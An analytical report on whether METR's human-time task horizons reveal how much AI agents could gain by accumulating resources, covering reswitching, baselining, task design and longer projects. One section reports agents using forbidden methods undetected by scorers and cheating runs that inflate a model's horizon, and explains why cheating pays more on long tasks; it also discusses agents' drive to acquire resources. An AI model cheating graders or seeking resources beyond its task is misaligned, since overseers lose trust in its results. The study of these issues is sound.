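Economists once hoped that a length of time could measure how much a production method relies on built-up means. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889) that roundabout methods tend to be more productive. For example, a farmer can drink from a spring with his hands, or he can first carve a pail or lay a channel of hollowed logs to bring the water to his house. Böhm-Bawerk measured how roundabout a method is by its average period of production, the average time between doing the work and getting the product, weighted by the amount of work.

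He expected lower interest rates to favour methods with longer average periods, because they make waiting cheaper. Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, made a counterexample famous during a dispute known as the Cambridge capital controversy. *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching* traces the underlying idea to Piero Sraffa's work of 1960. There are two ways to make the same quantity of champagne:

- The single-batch method uses 7 units of labour two years before the champagne is ready.
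- The split method uses 2 units of labour three years before and another 6 units one year before.

The average period is 2 years for the single-batch method and (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/8 = 1.5 years for the split method. A producer chooses whichever costs less once interest on the labour is included. At an interest rate r, with wages set to 1 per unit, the costs are

single batch: 7(1 + r)²

split: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

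Setting these equal and dividing by (1 + r) gives 2(1 + r)² − 7(1 + r) + 6 = 0, which has two solutions, r = 50% and r = 100%.

| Interest rate per year | Cost, single batch | Cost, split | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | Single batch |
| 25% | 10.94 | 11.41 | Single batch |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Split |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | Single batch |

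At interest rates below 50%, the single-batch method is cheaper because it needs less labour. Between 50% and 100%, the split method is cheaper because most of its labour comes late and gathers little interest. Above 100%, the single-batch method becomes cheaper again, because three years of compound interest on the split method's first two units of labour outweighs the savings from its later labour. Economists call this return to the earlier method "reswitching".

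Any single measure of duration would put the two methods in one fixed order. If a higher interest rate always favoured the shorter method, producers could switch at most once as the rate rose. They switch twice, so no single duration can rank the methods correctly at every interest rate. The individual dates of the work matter as well as their average.

Human completion time contains even less information than Böhm-Bawerk's average period of production, because it adds up the hours of work without recording how much time passed between any of the early work and its payoff.

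The comparison with AI tasks has limits. Samuelson compared two ways of making the same product, whereas a task horizon comes from many different tasks. Most benchmark tasks involve no interest, and at any single interest rate the two methods have a definite order. Reswitching also seems to be rare, according to most studies of how often it happens. The champagne example therefore rules out a universal law connecting time with investment, but human time could still correlate roughly with accumulation opportunities in a particular set of tasks.

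### Ability, payoff and disposition

A task horizon is direct evidence only about ability, which is how well an agent can carry out a long plan. An argument from long horizons to accumulation also involves payoff and disposition. Payoff is what the agent gains in its environment from building up means, minus what it gives up to do so. Disposition is how inclined the agent is to build up means when it could.

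Gallow's billionaire example shows why the payoff has to include the cost. Thorstad mainly distinguishes the payoff from an agent's disposition to pursue it. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI agent might likewise pass up a profitable opportunity because it was trained to stay within its assignment.

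An agent can also be disposed to gather means when doing so has no payoff. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they placed it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It gathered many more keys than it had use for, and doing so involved no long plan.

Some opportunities do require ability. Building a company can take months of connected decisions before any money comes in, and a model with a one-hour horizon would probably fail long before then. A longer horizon would remove that obstacle. A short horizon therefore gives some reassurance about such ventures, but less as horizons grow.

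But acquiring means often takes much less time than the project they are for. Suppose a forty-hour project would go faster with a second server, which takes a person 15 minutes to rent and set up. Under the success curve from METR's method, with the same steepness as in the earlier example, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a typical 15-minute task about 77% of the time and a typical forty-hour task 4% of the time. It could usually get the server but would rarely finish the project. If partial results were valuable, the server might still be worth having.

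Ability can also change the payoff. Turner and colleagues describe a map where going left leads to a choice of two final states, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of these can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect agent has more power on the right, 3/4 compared with 2/3. An agent that can't find the two rare actions has only 1/2 there, so it does better going left. More capable agents can therefore benefit from opportunities that are useless to weaker ones. Greater ability can also remove the benefit of an opportunity, as it did for the fast agent that gained nothing from a machine in task B.

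The reply is more convincing if training makes ability and disposition grow together. If developers lengthened horizons by training models on simulated businesses, where investing early brings the best results, the models might learn both to carry out long plans and to acquire resources. Training on long debugging problems could extend the horizon just as far while giving the models little reason to acquire anything. Two models with the same horizon could then behave very differently when offered a second server.

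## How the human times were obtained, and what they predict

A benchmark records only one time per task. For a job like task B, that time could be from 38 to 100 hours, depending on whether the people who did it could buy machines and thought of it. How METR collects its human times therefore affects whether a long time is evidence of an accumulation opportunity.

The human times in Kwa and colleagues' paper come from more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by people METR calls baseliners. Outside contractors attempted the tasks that take longer than about a minute, and METR staff did the single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. The baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

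### When the clock starts

A baseliner starts the clock with a degree, years of practice and a good knowledge of the usual tools. The recorded time leaves out the long time she spent acquiring these. The recorded length of a build-up task therefore depends on how much of the building up happened before the task began. A caterer who already has pans and reliable suppliers might prepare a wedding meal in two days, while someone who had to find both first might need two weeks.

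An AI agent may know more about programming tools than the baseliner does, but it may have no bank account, professional contacts or reputation. A person can rent a second server in 15 minutes, for example, if she already has a bank card and an identity the provider accepts. An agent that lacked either would face a longer job than the human time suggests, and would have to accumulate more to complete it. This difference matters less within METR's suite, because people and agents start in the same prepared environment.

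METR also chooses tasks that outsiders can do, so they require much less background than a typical task within a larger project. The measured times still include some preparation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took between 25% and 75% of the time.

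Starting the clock at a different point can change the results. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons on this benchmark doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the estimates partly explain the difference. For the easiest issues, the estimates were well below the times METR's contractors needed, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

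### Tools, helpers and the reward for speed

METR pays contractors bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than other baseliners. On a build-up task, this gives a contractor reason to build anything that shortens the job, but no reason to build something that helps only afterwards. If a script would save her ten minutes today and several hours over the next month, only the ten minutes would count toward her bonus.

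The bonus can only encourage people to use opportunities that the environment allows. Baseliners work on the same software platform as the AI agents, and Kwa and colleagues gave both the same affordances. This makes the comparison fair, but it also ties each human time to one environment. If baseliners did task B where no machines were for sale, their times could not be used to estimate how much time an agent could save by buying machines elsewhere.

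The times also don't measure what people could gain by recruiting colleagues, one of the most common ways to build up resources in a long project. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

The rules on AI assistants differ within the suite. METR discarded attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools on HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, but it allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. An AI assistant is a means because it can make later work faster. METR's fitted curve therefore mixes results from people with and without this means.

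### Which attempts count

METR uses only successful attempts to calculate human times. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded, and on longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues leave out failures because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. The pay also encouraged some people to guess or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures probably makes the recorded times of long tasks too short.

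On a build-up task, the effect of leaving out failed attempts depends on who fails. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. In a version of task B where everything happens ten times faster, someone who buys machines finishes in 3.8 hours, but someone who works by hand needs ten hours and would probably give up at eight, so METR would record only the time with machines. Investments can also fail. If several people spent hours building a tool that never worked and then gave up, METR would leave out their attempts too, and the remaining times would come from people who worked by hand.

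METR combines the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. Kwa and colleagues chose this because it predicts models' performance better than an ordinary average, which METR estimates would be about 25% higher. If one baseliner in the original version of task B bought machines and finished in 38.3 hours, while another worked by hand for 100, the geometric mean would be 62 hours, far from either time.

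Averaging also discards the spread in people's times, which is a possible clue. People who finish a task in a third of the time that others need may have found a way to build up means, but they could also be more skilled or luckier. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task, which would make it hard to tell these explanations apart.

### Times that METR estimated or fixed in advance

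Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates of the human time for 21 of 169 tasks. METR relied more on estimates as it added longer tasks. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for five of them and estimated the other 26 (84%). Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times across the whole suite of 228 tasks at 29%.

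For the original estimates, METR's researchers considered trial runs that hadn't followed its strict timing conditions, as well as similar tasks that people had completed. Both methods required assumptions about how a person would do the task. Someone estimating task B would say 100 hours if they pictured the work done by hand, but 38 if they thought of buying machines. A comparison with similar tasks helps only if those tasks offer similar opportunities to accumulate resources.

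Random errors of this kind hardly affect METR's main result, because the tasks' lengths range over a factor of roughly 10,000. Consistent errors are more worrying. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has pointed out that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Such errors matter even more for accumulation, because the whole difference in task B between working by hand and making the best use of machines is a factor of 2.6.

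METR's November 2026 update probably still relies on estimates for many of its longest tasks. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, and Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on difficulty estimation as well as baselining. Timing people on such tasks also takes many hours of work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, so sixteen such tasks would take more hours than all the attempts in the original paper.

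For RE-Bench, METR gave contractors eight hours to get the best score they could, then rated each task as eight hours long. The pass mark for AI models was the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. When the time limit is fixed, building up means can improve the score but can't shorten the recorded time. If task B stopped after 30 hours, for example, buying three machines would increase the number of units delivered, but the task's recorded length would still be 30 hours.

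### Contractors and maintainers of the same code

Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors with maintainers is direct evidence that means built up beforehand change the measured time. They took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one of them in two, because it described two separate jobs. The people who maintained the code recorded how long they took to fix each issue, and outside contractors attempted the same issues. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for one that required fundamental changes to 1 for one that was ready to use. Four of the six jobs have times for both groups:

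| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The maintainers needed 82% to 95% less time than the contractors. These percentages are similar to the share saved in task B, but they exclude the time spent learning the code, which the maintainers had done before the clock started. Whether that learning is worthwhile depends on how much work follows. Suppose a newcomer needs 76 minutes to learn the code and five minutes for each fix after that. One fix takes her 81 minutes, and twenty take just under three hours. If she had to learn the code again for each fix, twenty would take 27 hours.

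There are only four pairs, and in the third the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The ratios also reflect more than familiarity with the code, because some contractors didn't know the tools and techniques it used. One of their questions was "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method). Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to come from chance alone.

The comparison gives some support to the idea that accumulation helps more on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as a milestone for AI partly because new employees take about that long to settle in and start producing value. A task that takes a newcomer a month could therefore include a lot of early learning that helps later in the task.

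Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models on the issues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The contractors' times predicted the models' success rates fairly well, but the maintainers' times predicted them poorly. For instance, a maintainer took five minutes to resolve Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files, but no model completed it in about 30 runs. The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons, though. The models could use the tools that had puzzled the contractors but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

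### How well human time predicts success

Human time predicts model success well across METR's tasks as a whole. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

Nguyen and Fithian examined this relationship more closely, using results from 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the size of the increase vary with length, and estimated each task's difficulty from its human time, its family of similar tasks and which models succeeded. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch improved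 predictions for tasks left out of the fit on all 12 measures they used.

The time people spend on instructions may help explain the flat stretch. If reading and submitting take up much of a ten-minute task, its human time depends partly on work that has little to do with its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation.

They also list conditions for a horizon to be a meaningful measure of ability. One is that human time means the same thing across tasks, which they assume so they can focus on prediction. This assumption may not hold when studying accumulation. Tasks A and B both take about 38 hours, but the time for B is for someone who has found the best plan for buying machines.

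Human time predicts models' success less well outside METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found a low correlation between human time and success in understanding videos, and another study that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. The pay for freelance programming jobs in the SWE-Lancer benchmark doesn't correlate with models' success. In METR's note on the limits of its method, Kwa writes that pay should be a reasonable substitute for hours of work and that he doesn't know why it fails as a predictor.

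*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests AI agents on 108 ordinary computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, emails and bank records. Two annotators timed each task to estimate how long a skilled user would need, and the median was about 1.6 hours. Longer tasks were harder for the agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks with estimated human times under 45 minutes, but no model in this comparison completed any task with an estimate above 163 minutes.

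Short tasks weren't reliably easy, however. The benchmark's creators called a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available marks on average, and easy if they earned more than 70%. By this standard, 76% of tasks over two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of tasks under half an hour. Only 11% of those short tasks were easy. (The reported percentages for short tasks are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine of them.)

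One difficulty was a pop-up window that kept moving across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. *OSWORLD 2.0* states that difficulty for agents reflects "what a task demands as well as how long it takes". Longer tasks required more steps from agents, but the number of steps alone didn't determine whether they succeeded.

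### Inferring human time from success

If human time predicts which tasks models can do, it should be possible to work backwards from the models' results to the human time. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did this with a standard method from educational testing. They assumed that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is a model's ability, b is a task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated all three from a table of which models succeeded on which tasks, covering METR's suite and several other benchmarks. Only about half the possible combinations of model and task had results, but the estimates of difficulty changed little when they removed half of those.

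Liu and colleagues used human times only in the next step, when they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. With this line, they could estimate human times for other benchmarks without reading the tasks or timing anyone. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time. That test covered only challenges that at least one model had solved, because the method can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails.

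Liu and colleagues also estimated that horizons double about every six months, close to the pace in METR's original paper. Their result supports METR's use of human time as a scale for difficulty. But their method estimates a task's human time without using any information about whether the task has dependent steps, requires a search or offers something worth buying. If a chain of steps and a build-up task had the same pattern of successes and failures, the method would assign them the same human time.

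The estimates can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the amount of work. A task with a moving pop-up might take a person two minutes, but if only the strongest models could do it, its estimated human time would probably be hours.

### Why predicting difficulty doesn't reveal structure

Suppose a benchmark has tasks of two, four and eight hours, and half the tasks of each length are chains like task A while the other half reward building up means, as task B does. Suppose also that a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of the two-hour tasks, 50% of the four-hour tasks and 35% of the eight-hour tasks, regardless of kind. Human time then predicts the model's success rate exactly, but anyone who used it to guess whether a task was a chain or a build-up task would be right only half the time.

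Real models might do better on one kind of task than on the other. That difference would add scatter around METR's curve, but so could many other things, including missing knowledge, poor perception and errors in the human times. We couldn't tell how much of the scatter came from opportunities to build up means without examining the tasks.

The relationship could also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, the longest human time in the data they analysed. If investment helped more often in week-long tasks than in shorter ones, the curve might become steeper for models that invest badly or flatter for models that invest well. But a bend alone wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because the curve already has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where instructions are a likelier explanation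 than investment.

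## What the timed tasks contain, and how they are scored

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers don't train models on them. But it has publicly described some tasks and several ways the whole suite differs from ordinary work, which is enough to roughly check how often the tasks offer accumulation opportunities.

Kwa and colleagues used about 170 tasks: 66 single-step ones, 97 from HCAST and the seven in RE-Bench. An HCAST task consists of instructions, starter resources (such as code, data and documentation) and a program that computes the score. An agent can solve every HCAST task by editing text from a command line. It therefore starts with most of what it needs and never has to raise money or recruit anyone.

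### What the environments leave out

Kwa and colleagues list five differences between their tasks and real ones, and all five affect what an agent could gain by accumulating.

None of the single-step tasks and few of the HCAST tasks noticeably require economical use of a limited resource. In task B, the worker had to give up ten finished units for each machine, so she had to decide whether a machine was worth buying. If machines were free, she would take as many as she could use on the first morning, and we could not judge her ability to invest from her success. RE-Bench seems to be an exception, since at least one of its problems strictly limits the size of experiments. All the RE-Bench problems are eight hours long, so limited resources may be more common among METR's long tasks because some of those tasks come from RE-Bench.

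No task involves other autonomous agents, so an agent can't hire or trade and has no competitors. Competition can be a strong reason to accumulate, because a rival who invests first may take the customers.

Very few tasks have a penalty for a single mistake, apart from submitting an answer too early. This is partly because METR would have to pay for many more attempts to get a time from a successful one if a slip in the sixth hour could ruin an attempt. Investment decisions, by contrast, are often hard to undo, since money spent on the wrong machine may be gone. The task environments also change little unless the agent acts, so prices don't rise and supplies don't run out while it prepares.

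Finally, a program scores every task, so METR has to decide in advance what counts as success. At work, as Lee points out, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals may change during a project. Money and spare capacity are especially useful to someone who doesn't yet know what she will need, for the same reason that the landing in the two-door building had more power than the single room. An agent with one fixed goal has less reason to keep its options open, and anything it still holds when the task ends adds nothing to its score.

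The tasks also require little background, which can hide how much a short job depends on having the means to do it. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asks why people still write their own emails when most take less than an hour and AI systems can write well. He answers that the systems often lack information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences. Giving an AI access to someone's calendar is easy, but giving it a record of their in-person conversations might require new infrastructure and a change in social norms. A ten-minute email can therefore depend on access that takes far longer to arrange. In METR's suite, the starter files supply most of the background, so opportunities to gain such access rarely arise.

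### The messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that might make real tasks harder than benchmark tasks, such as limited resources, a changing environment, a new situation and scoring that is not purely automatic. They then rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on these factors. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

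Limited resources are most directly relevant to building up means. A changing environment, other agents and mistakes with serious consequences also affect whether doing so is worthwhile. Novelty can make a task harder without giving the agent anything useful to acquire.

Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are closer to real software work. Kwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that the trend matters more than the level. They found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Both results come from models released by early 2025. Even the messier half involved no other agents and few tight resource limits,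 so the trend there is weak evidence about work that involves both.

The total score is also a poor guide to accumulation because it gives every factor equal weight. Of the 1,820 ways a task can have four of the 16 factors, three quarters don't include limited resources. Two tasks could both score 4 even if one requires careful budgeting and the other is instead unfamiliar and hard to check.

### Six published tasks

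The table describes six of METR's tasks, from one minute to eight hours long. The times and descriptions are METR's. The last two columns are this report's judgements, based on those short descriptions, and someone who had done the tasks might disagree with them.

| Task | Human time | Why it takes a person that long | Would extra means shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up simple facts on Wikipedia | 1 minute | Finding and reading the right page | No, because any preparation would take too long |
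| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | Learning the file format and searching for the error | Hardly, though a person who already knew the software would be faster |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | Inferring the rules and correcting wrong guesses | Slightly, with a script that checks each attempt against the examples |
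| Make a program that tests trades on past data 30 times faster, using a graphics chip | 8 hours | Learning, and many rounds of changing, testing and timing the code | Somewhat, with automatic tests and timings |
| Predict the best design for a language model from much smaller training runs | 8 hours (fixed) | Waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next | Yes, with more computing power |
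| Get the older model GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | 8 hours (fixed) | Trying different prompts and ways of using the model | Yes, with a fast way to test ideas on practice problems |

The first four tasks somewhat support the idea that more preparation is worthwhile on longer tasks. Suppose automatic tests for the trading program take 30 minutes to write and save four minutes after every change to the code. Over 40 changes, they save a net 130 minutes. On a shorter job with four changes, they would take 14 minutes longer to write than they saved. Long programming tasks probably involve more rounds of testing than short ones, so such tools should be worth building more often as tasks get longer.

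But these tools are small, and the programmer makes them from what is already in the environment. An agent that writes its own tests is hardly acquiring resources in the sense that people worried about instrumental convergence have in mind.

The language-model task comes closer to offering an accumulation opportunity. The agent has to find the best balance between model size and number of training steps for a model that will use 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations in training. Each of its experiments must use fewer than 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth of that amount. More processors would be valuable because the agent could run more experiments at once, but the published description includes no way to buy them, so the opportunity to accumulate them is missing.

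The last two tasks have a fixed length, so extra resources would only raise the score. All three tasks count as eight hours on METR's scale, although they reward different resources, and by different amounts.

Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and the results don't suggest that bad investment was the main obstacle either. Poor planning or choice of tools, the category where bad investments would most naturally fall, accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. GPT-4 most often repeated actions that had already failed (12 runs), while o1 most often gave up too early (16 runs). The sample is small, both models are old, and a run that ended early might have gone better with preparation. Still, if early investment had mattered most in these tasks, poor planning would probably have caused more of the failures.

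A model may also remember solutions from its training, an advantage METR's timed professionals lacked. Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He could match 35 of the 46 groups of similar HCAST tasks in METR's original suite to the contamination ratings in the HCAST paper. Eleven of those 35 groups had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. A model that remembers a solution can skip hours of search or learning, so the human time overstates how much it could gain from building tools.

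Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work. This matters for build-up tasks because it gave people less reason to look for a tool that shortens the job. But METR also paid bonuses for speed. By Witkin's account, the fastest person to complete a task received a bonus equal to her hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. At $80 an hour, someone who cut a four-hour task to two hours would lose $160 in wages. If the average was four hours and she was the fastest, she would receive a $320 bonus. She would come out ahead on average if building the tool raised her chance of being fastest by more than 50 percentage points, so the pay encouraged shortcuts mainly among people who expected to be fastest.

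### Means gained outside the rules

An automatic scorer may reward an agent that uses methods the task forbids. In one RE-Bench problem, the agent must build a text-prediction model using only a limited set of operations, which excludes division and exponentiation. Kwa and colleagues report that agents sometimes used forbidden methods indirectly, in ways the scorer couldn't detect, but they judged that this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

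By June 2026, cheating could change a headline figure enormously. METR's post that month on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave three estimates of its 50% horizon:

- 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out
- over 270 hours if they count as successes

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of roughly four and a half doublings. That is more than a year of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

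Suppose an agent attempts a 24-hour task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. If these rates were typical of 24-hour tasks, a success curve as steep as in the earlier examples would put the agent's horizon at about 9, 24 or 64 hours. Because the curve is shallow, a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

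A horizon measures different things depending on how runs with cheating are treated. Counting them as failures measures how often the agent succeeds within the rules, although an agent that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Leaving them out rests on the assumption that, without cheating, the agent would have succeeded in them about as often as in its other runs. Counting them as successes measures whether the agent can produce a result the scorer accepts, by any means.

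Illicit access is another means that could be more valuable on tasks that take humans longer. METR recorded the screens of the people it timed, partly to prevent cheating, so the human times are for honest work. Suppose an agent can find a hidden answer file in 20 minutes. This saves it no time on a task it could do honestly in 20 minutes, but saves 9 hours and 40 minutes on one that would take it ten hours. An agent therefore has more reason to cheat on longer tasks if cheating on them doesn't take longer.

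The size of the spread for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show how often the model acquired resources, because an agent can cheat without acquiring anything, for example by writing the expected output directly into its program. To find strategies that involve acquiring resources, someone would have to read the runs and record what resources the agent obtained and how it used them.

### What the tasks of November 2026 changed

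METR had been running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated and said the method would need longer tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports that the suite then had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

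Kinniment and colleagues' November update included longer tasks, a task on designing evaluations, and one in which models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

The design task and the scoring task are both open-ended, but the design task offers more scope for building up means. Scoring an argument requires careful reading and good judgement, and it is hard to see how money or more computers would help much. Someone designing an evaluation could benefit from preparation, such as running a small trial or asking researchers what they need. Even so, a useless design isn't evidence that the model invested badly, because the model may have misjudged what was worth measuring.

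Longer tasks also tend to cost more, and a larger budget leaves more room for early investment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder. Poor investment could contribute to this, but the costlier tasks were also harder, so weak reasoning or a shortage of good ideas could equally explain it.

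One explanation for the weaker results on judgement is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. But an investment can be slow to pay off and still be easy to check. At the end of task B, for instance, a program could count the delivered units. Models might therefore learn to invest well in such settings while remaining poor judges of research ideas.

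### Whether tasks of weeks or months contain more building up

The best reason to expect more accumulation in longer tasks is that people often have to prepare only once, however long the project, so preparation is more worthwhile in a longer one. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that METR's chart covers jobs of a day or two, when a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. These projects presumably include more hiring, planning and spending on equipment.

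Kwa and colleagues' milestone of one month (167 working hours) also suggests this. They cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. Founding a startup consists largely of building up resources, because a founder raises money, finds staff and wins customers before the business can support itself.

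Helpers may also become more useful as tasks get longer. Cotra argues that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on everything that came before. The parts of an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting one another, so one person would probably still finish fastest. But on a month-long project, a team can write a design document, divide up the work, and build an online shop's checkout page and inventory system at the same time.

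Suppose six hours of an eight-hour task must be done in order, and four people can split the other two equally. The team finishes in 6.5 hours. If the first worker spends three hours recruiting and briefing each of the other three before they start, the total rises to 15.5 hours, almost twice as long as working alone. In a 167-hour task, suppose 47 hours must be done in order and the team can split the other 120 equally. With the same nine hours of recruiting and briefing, the team finishes in 86 hours, so the helpers save almost half the time.

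A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. Comparing the two would also help with the question of accumulation, because the gap shows how much time helpers can save, provided that the team time includes finding and briefing them. Cotra says the two times have been very similar for the tasks in METR's suite, which then ran up to perhaps 20 hours. If so, helpers would have saved little time on those tasks even if METR had allowed them. She expects the gap to grow as tasks get longer.

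But the same argument makes it unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting several months are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the parts, and together they could make progress on work of almost any size. A group of agents might then be able to build a large organisation long before any one model had a year-long horizon.

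Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Ho similarly argues that an AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't run the economy, because breaking large jobs into such tiny pieces would lose too much context. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole might take two months, and the helpers couldn't begin until this investment was complete. If so, an agent with a one-week horizon would probably fail at the division, so a longer horizon would matter a great deal for this form of accumulation.

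METR's choice of tasks could also weaken the connection between a task's length and its opportunities for accumulation. If METR strictly applied its rule against easily divided tasks to month-long work, it would exclude many of the projects in which helpers save the most time. More of the remaining tasks would resemble Cotra's example of a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year. A less strict rule would keep projects that need careful planning before anyone can divide them, and these may reward building up a team. Two suites with the same range of task lengths could therefore offer very different opportunities for accumulation.

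In his note for METR, Kwa warns that the kinds of work METR's task suite represents are not very well defined, so different reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends. Some evidence suggests that modest changes to the suite make little difference. When METR moved to an expanded suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR 2026). But the expanded suite stayed fairly close to the original, and there may be many more ways to choose representative month-long tasks than day-long ones.

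He also asks what a three-year horizon would mean. The AI might replace a person on a three-year project while a manager gives it the usual feedback, or it might do the whole job independently. METR's tasks can't settle this, because none involves a continuing exchange with a person. The difference matters for accumulation because an employee whose manager provides a budget, a team and passwords has little need to acquire them, while someone working alone on the same project might spend months doing so.

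Some very long tasks already seem to need few outside resources. Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer), which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected. Someone writing a compiler benefits from good tests and tools, like the person speeding up the trading program. She has less use for investors or a sales team, even though the work may take longer than opening a small shop.

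Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, more broadly doubts that length measures difficulty or agency at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, Scholl writes, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. The comparison is even less helpful for accumulation, because the longer project relied less on acquired means. A theorist needs little beyond time, education and paper, while an Arctic voyage needs a ship, a crew and years of supplies.

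Scholl's other examples also show that tasks can be difficult for very different reasons. Digging a canal across Mexico would take one person with a shovel a very long time, but excavators would make it much faster. Persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine could also take years, but it is much less clear what anyone could buy to speed that up.

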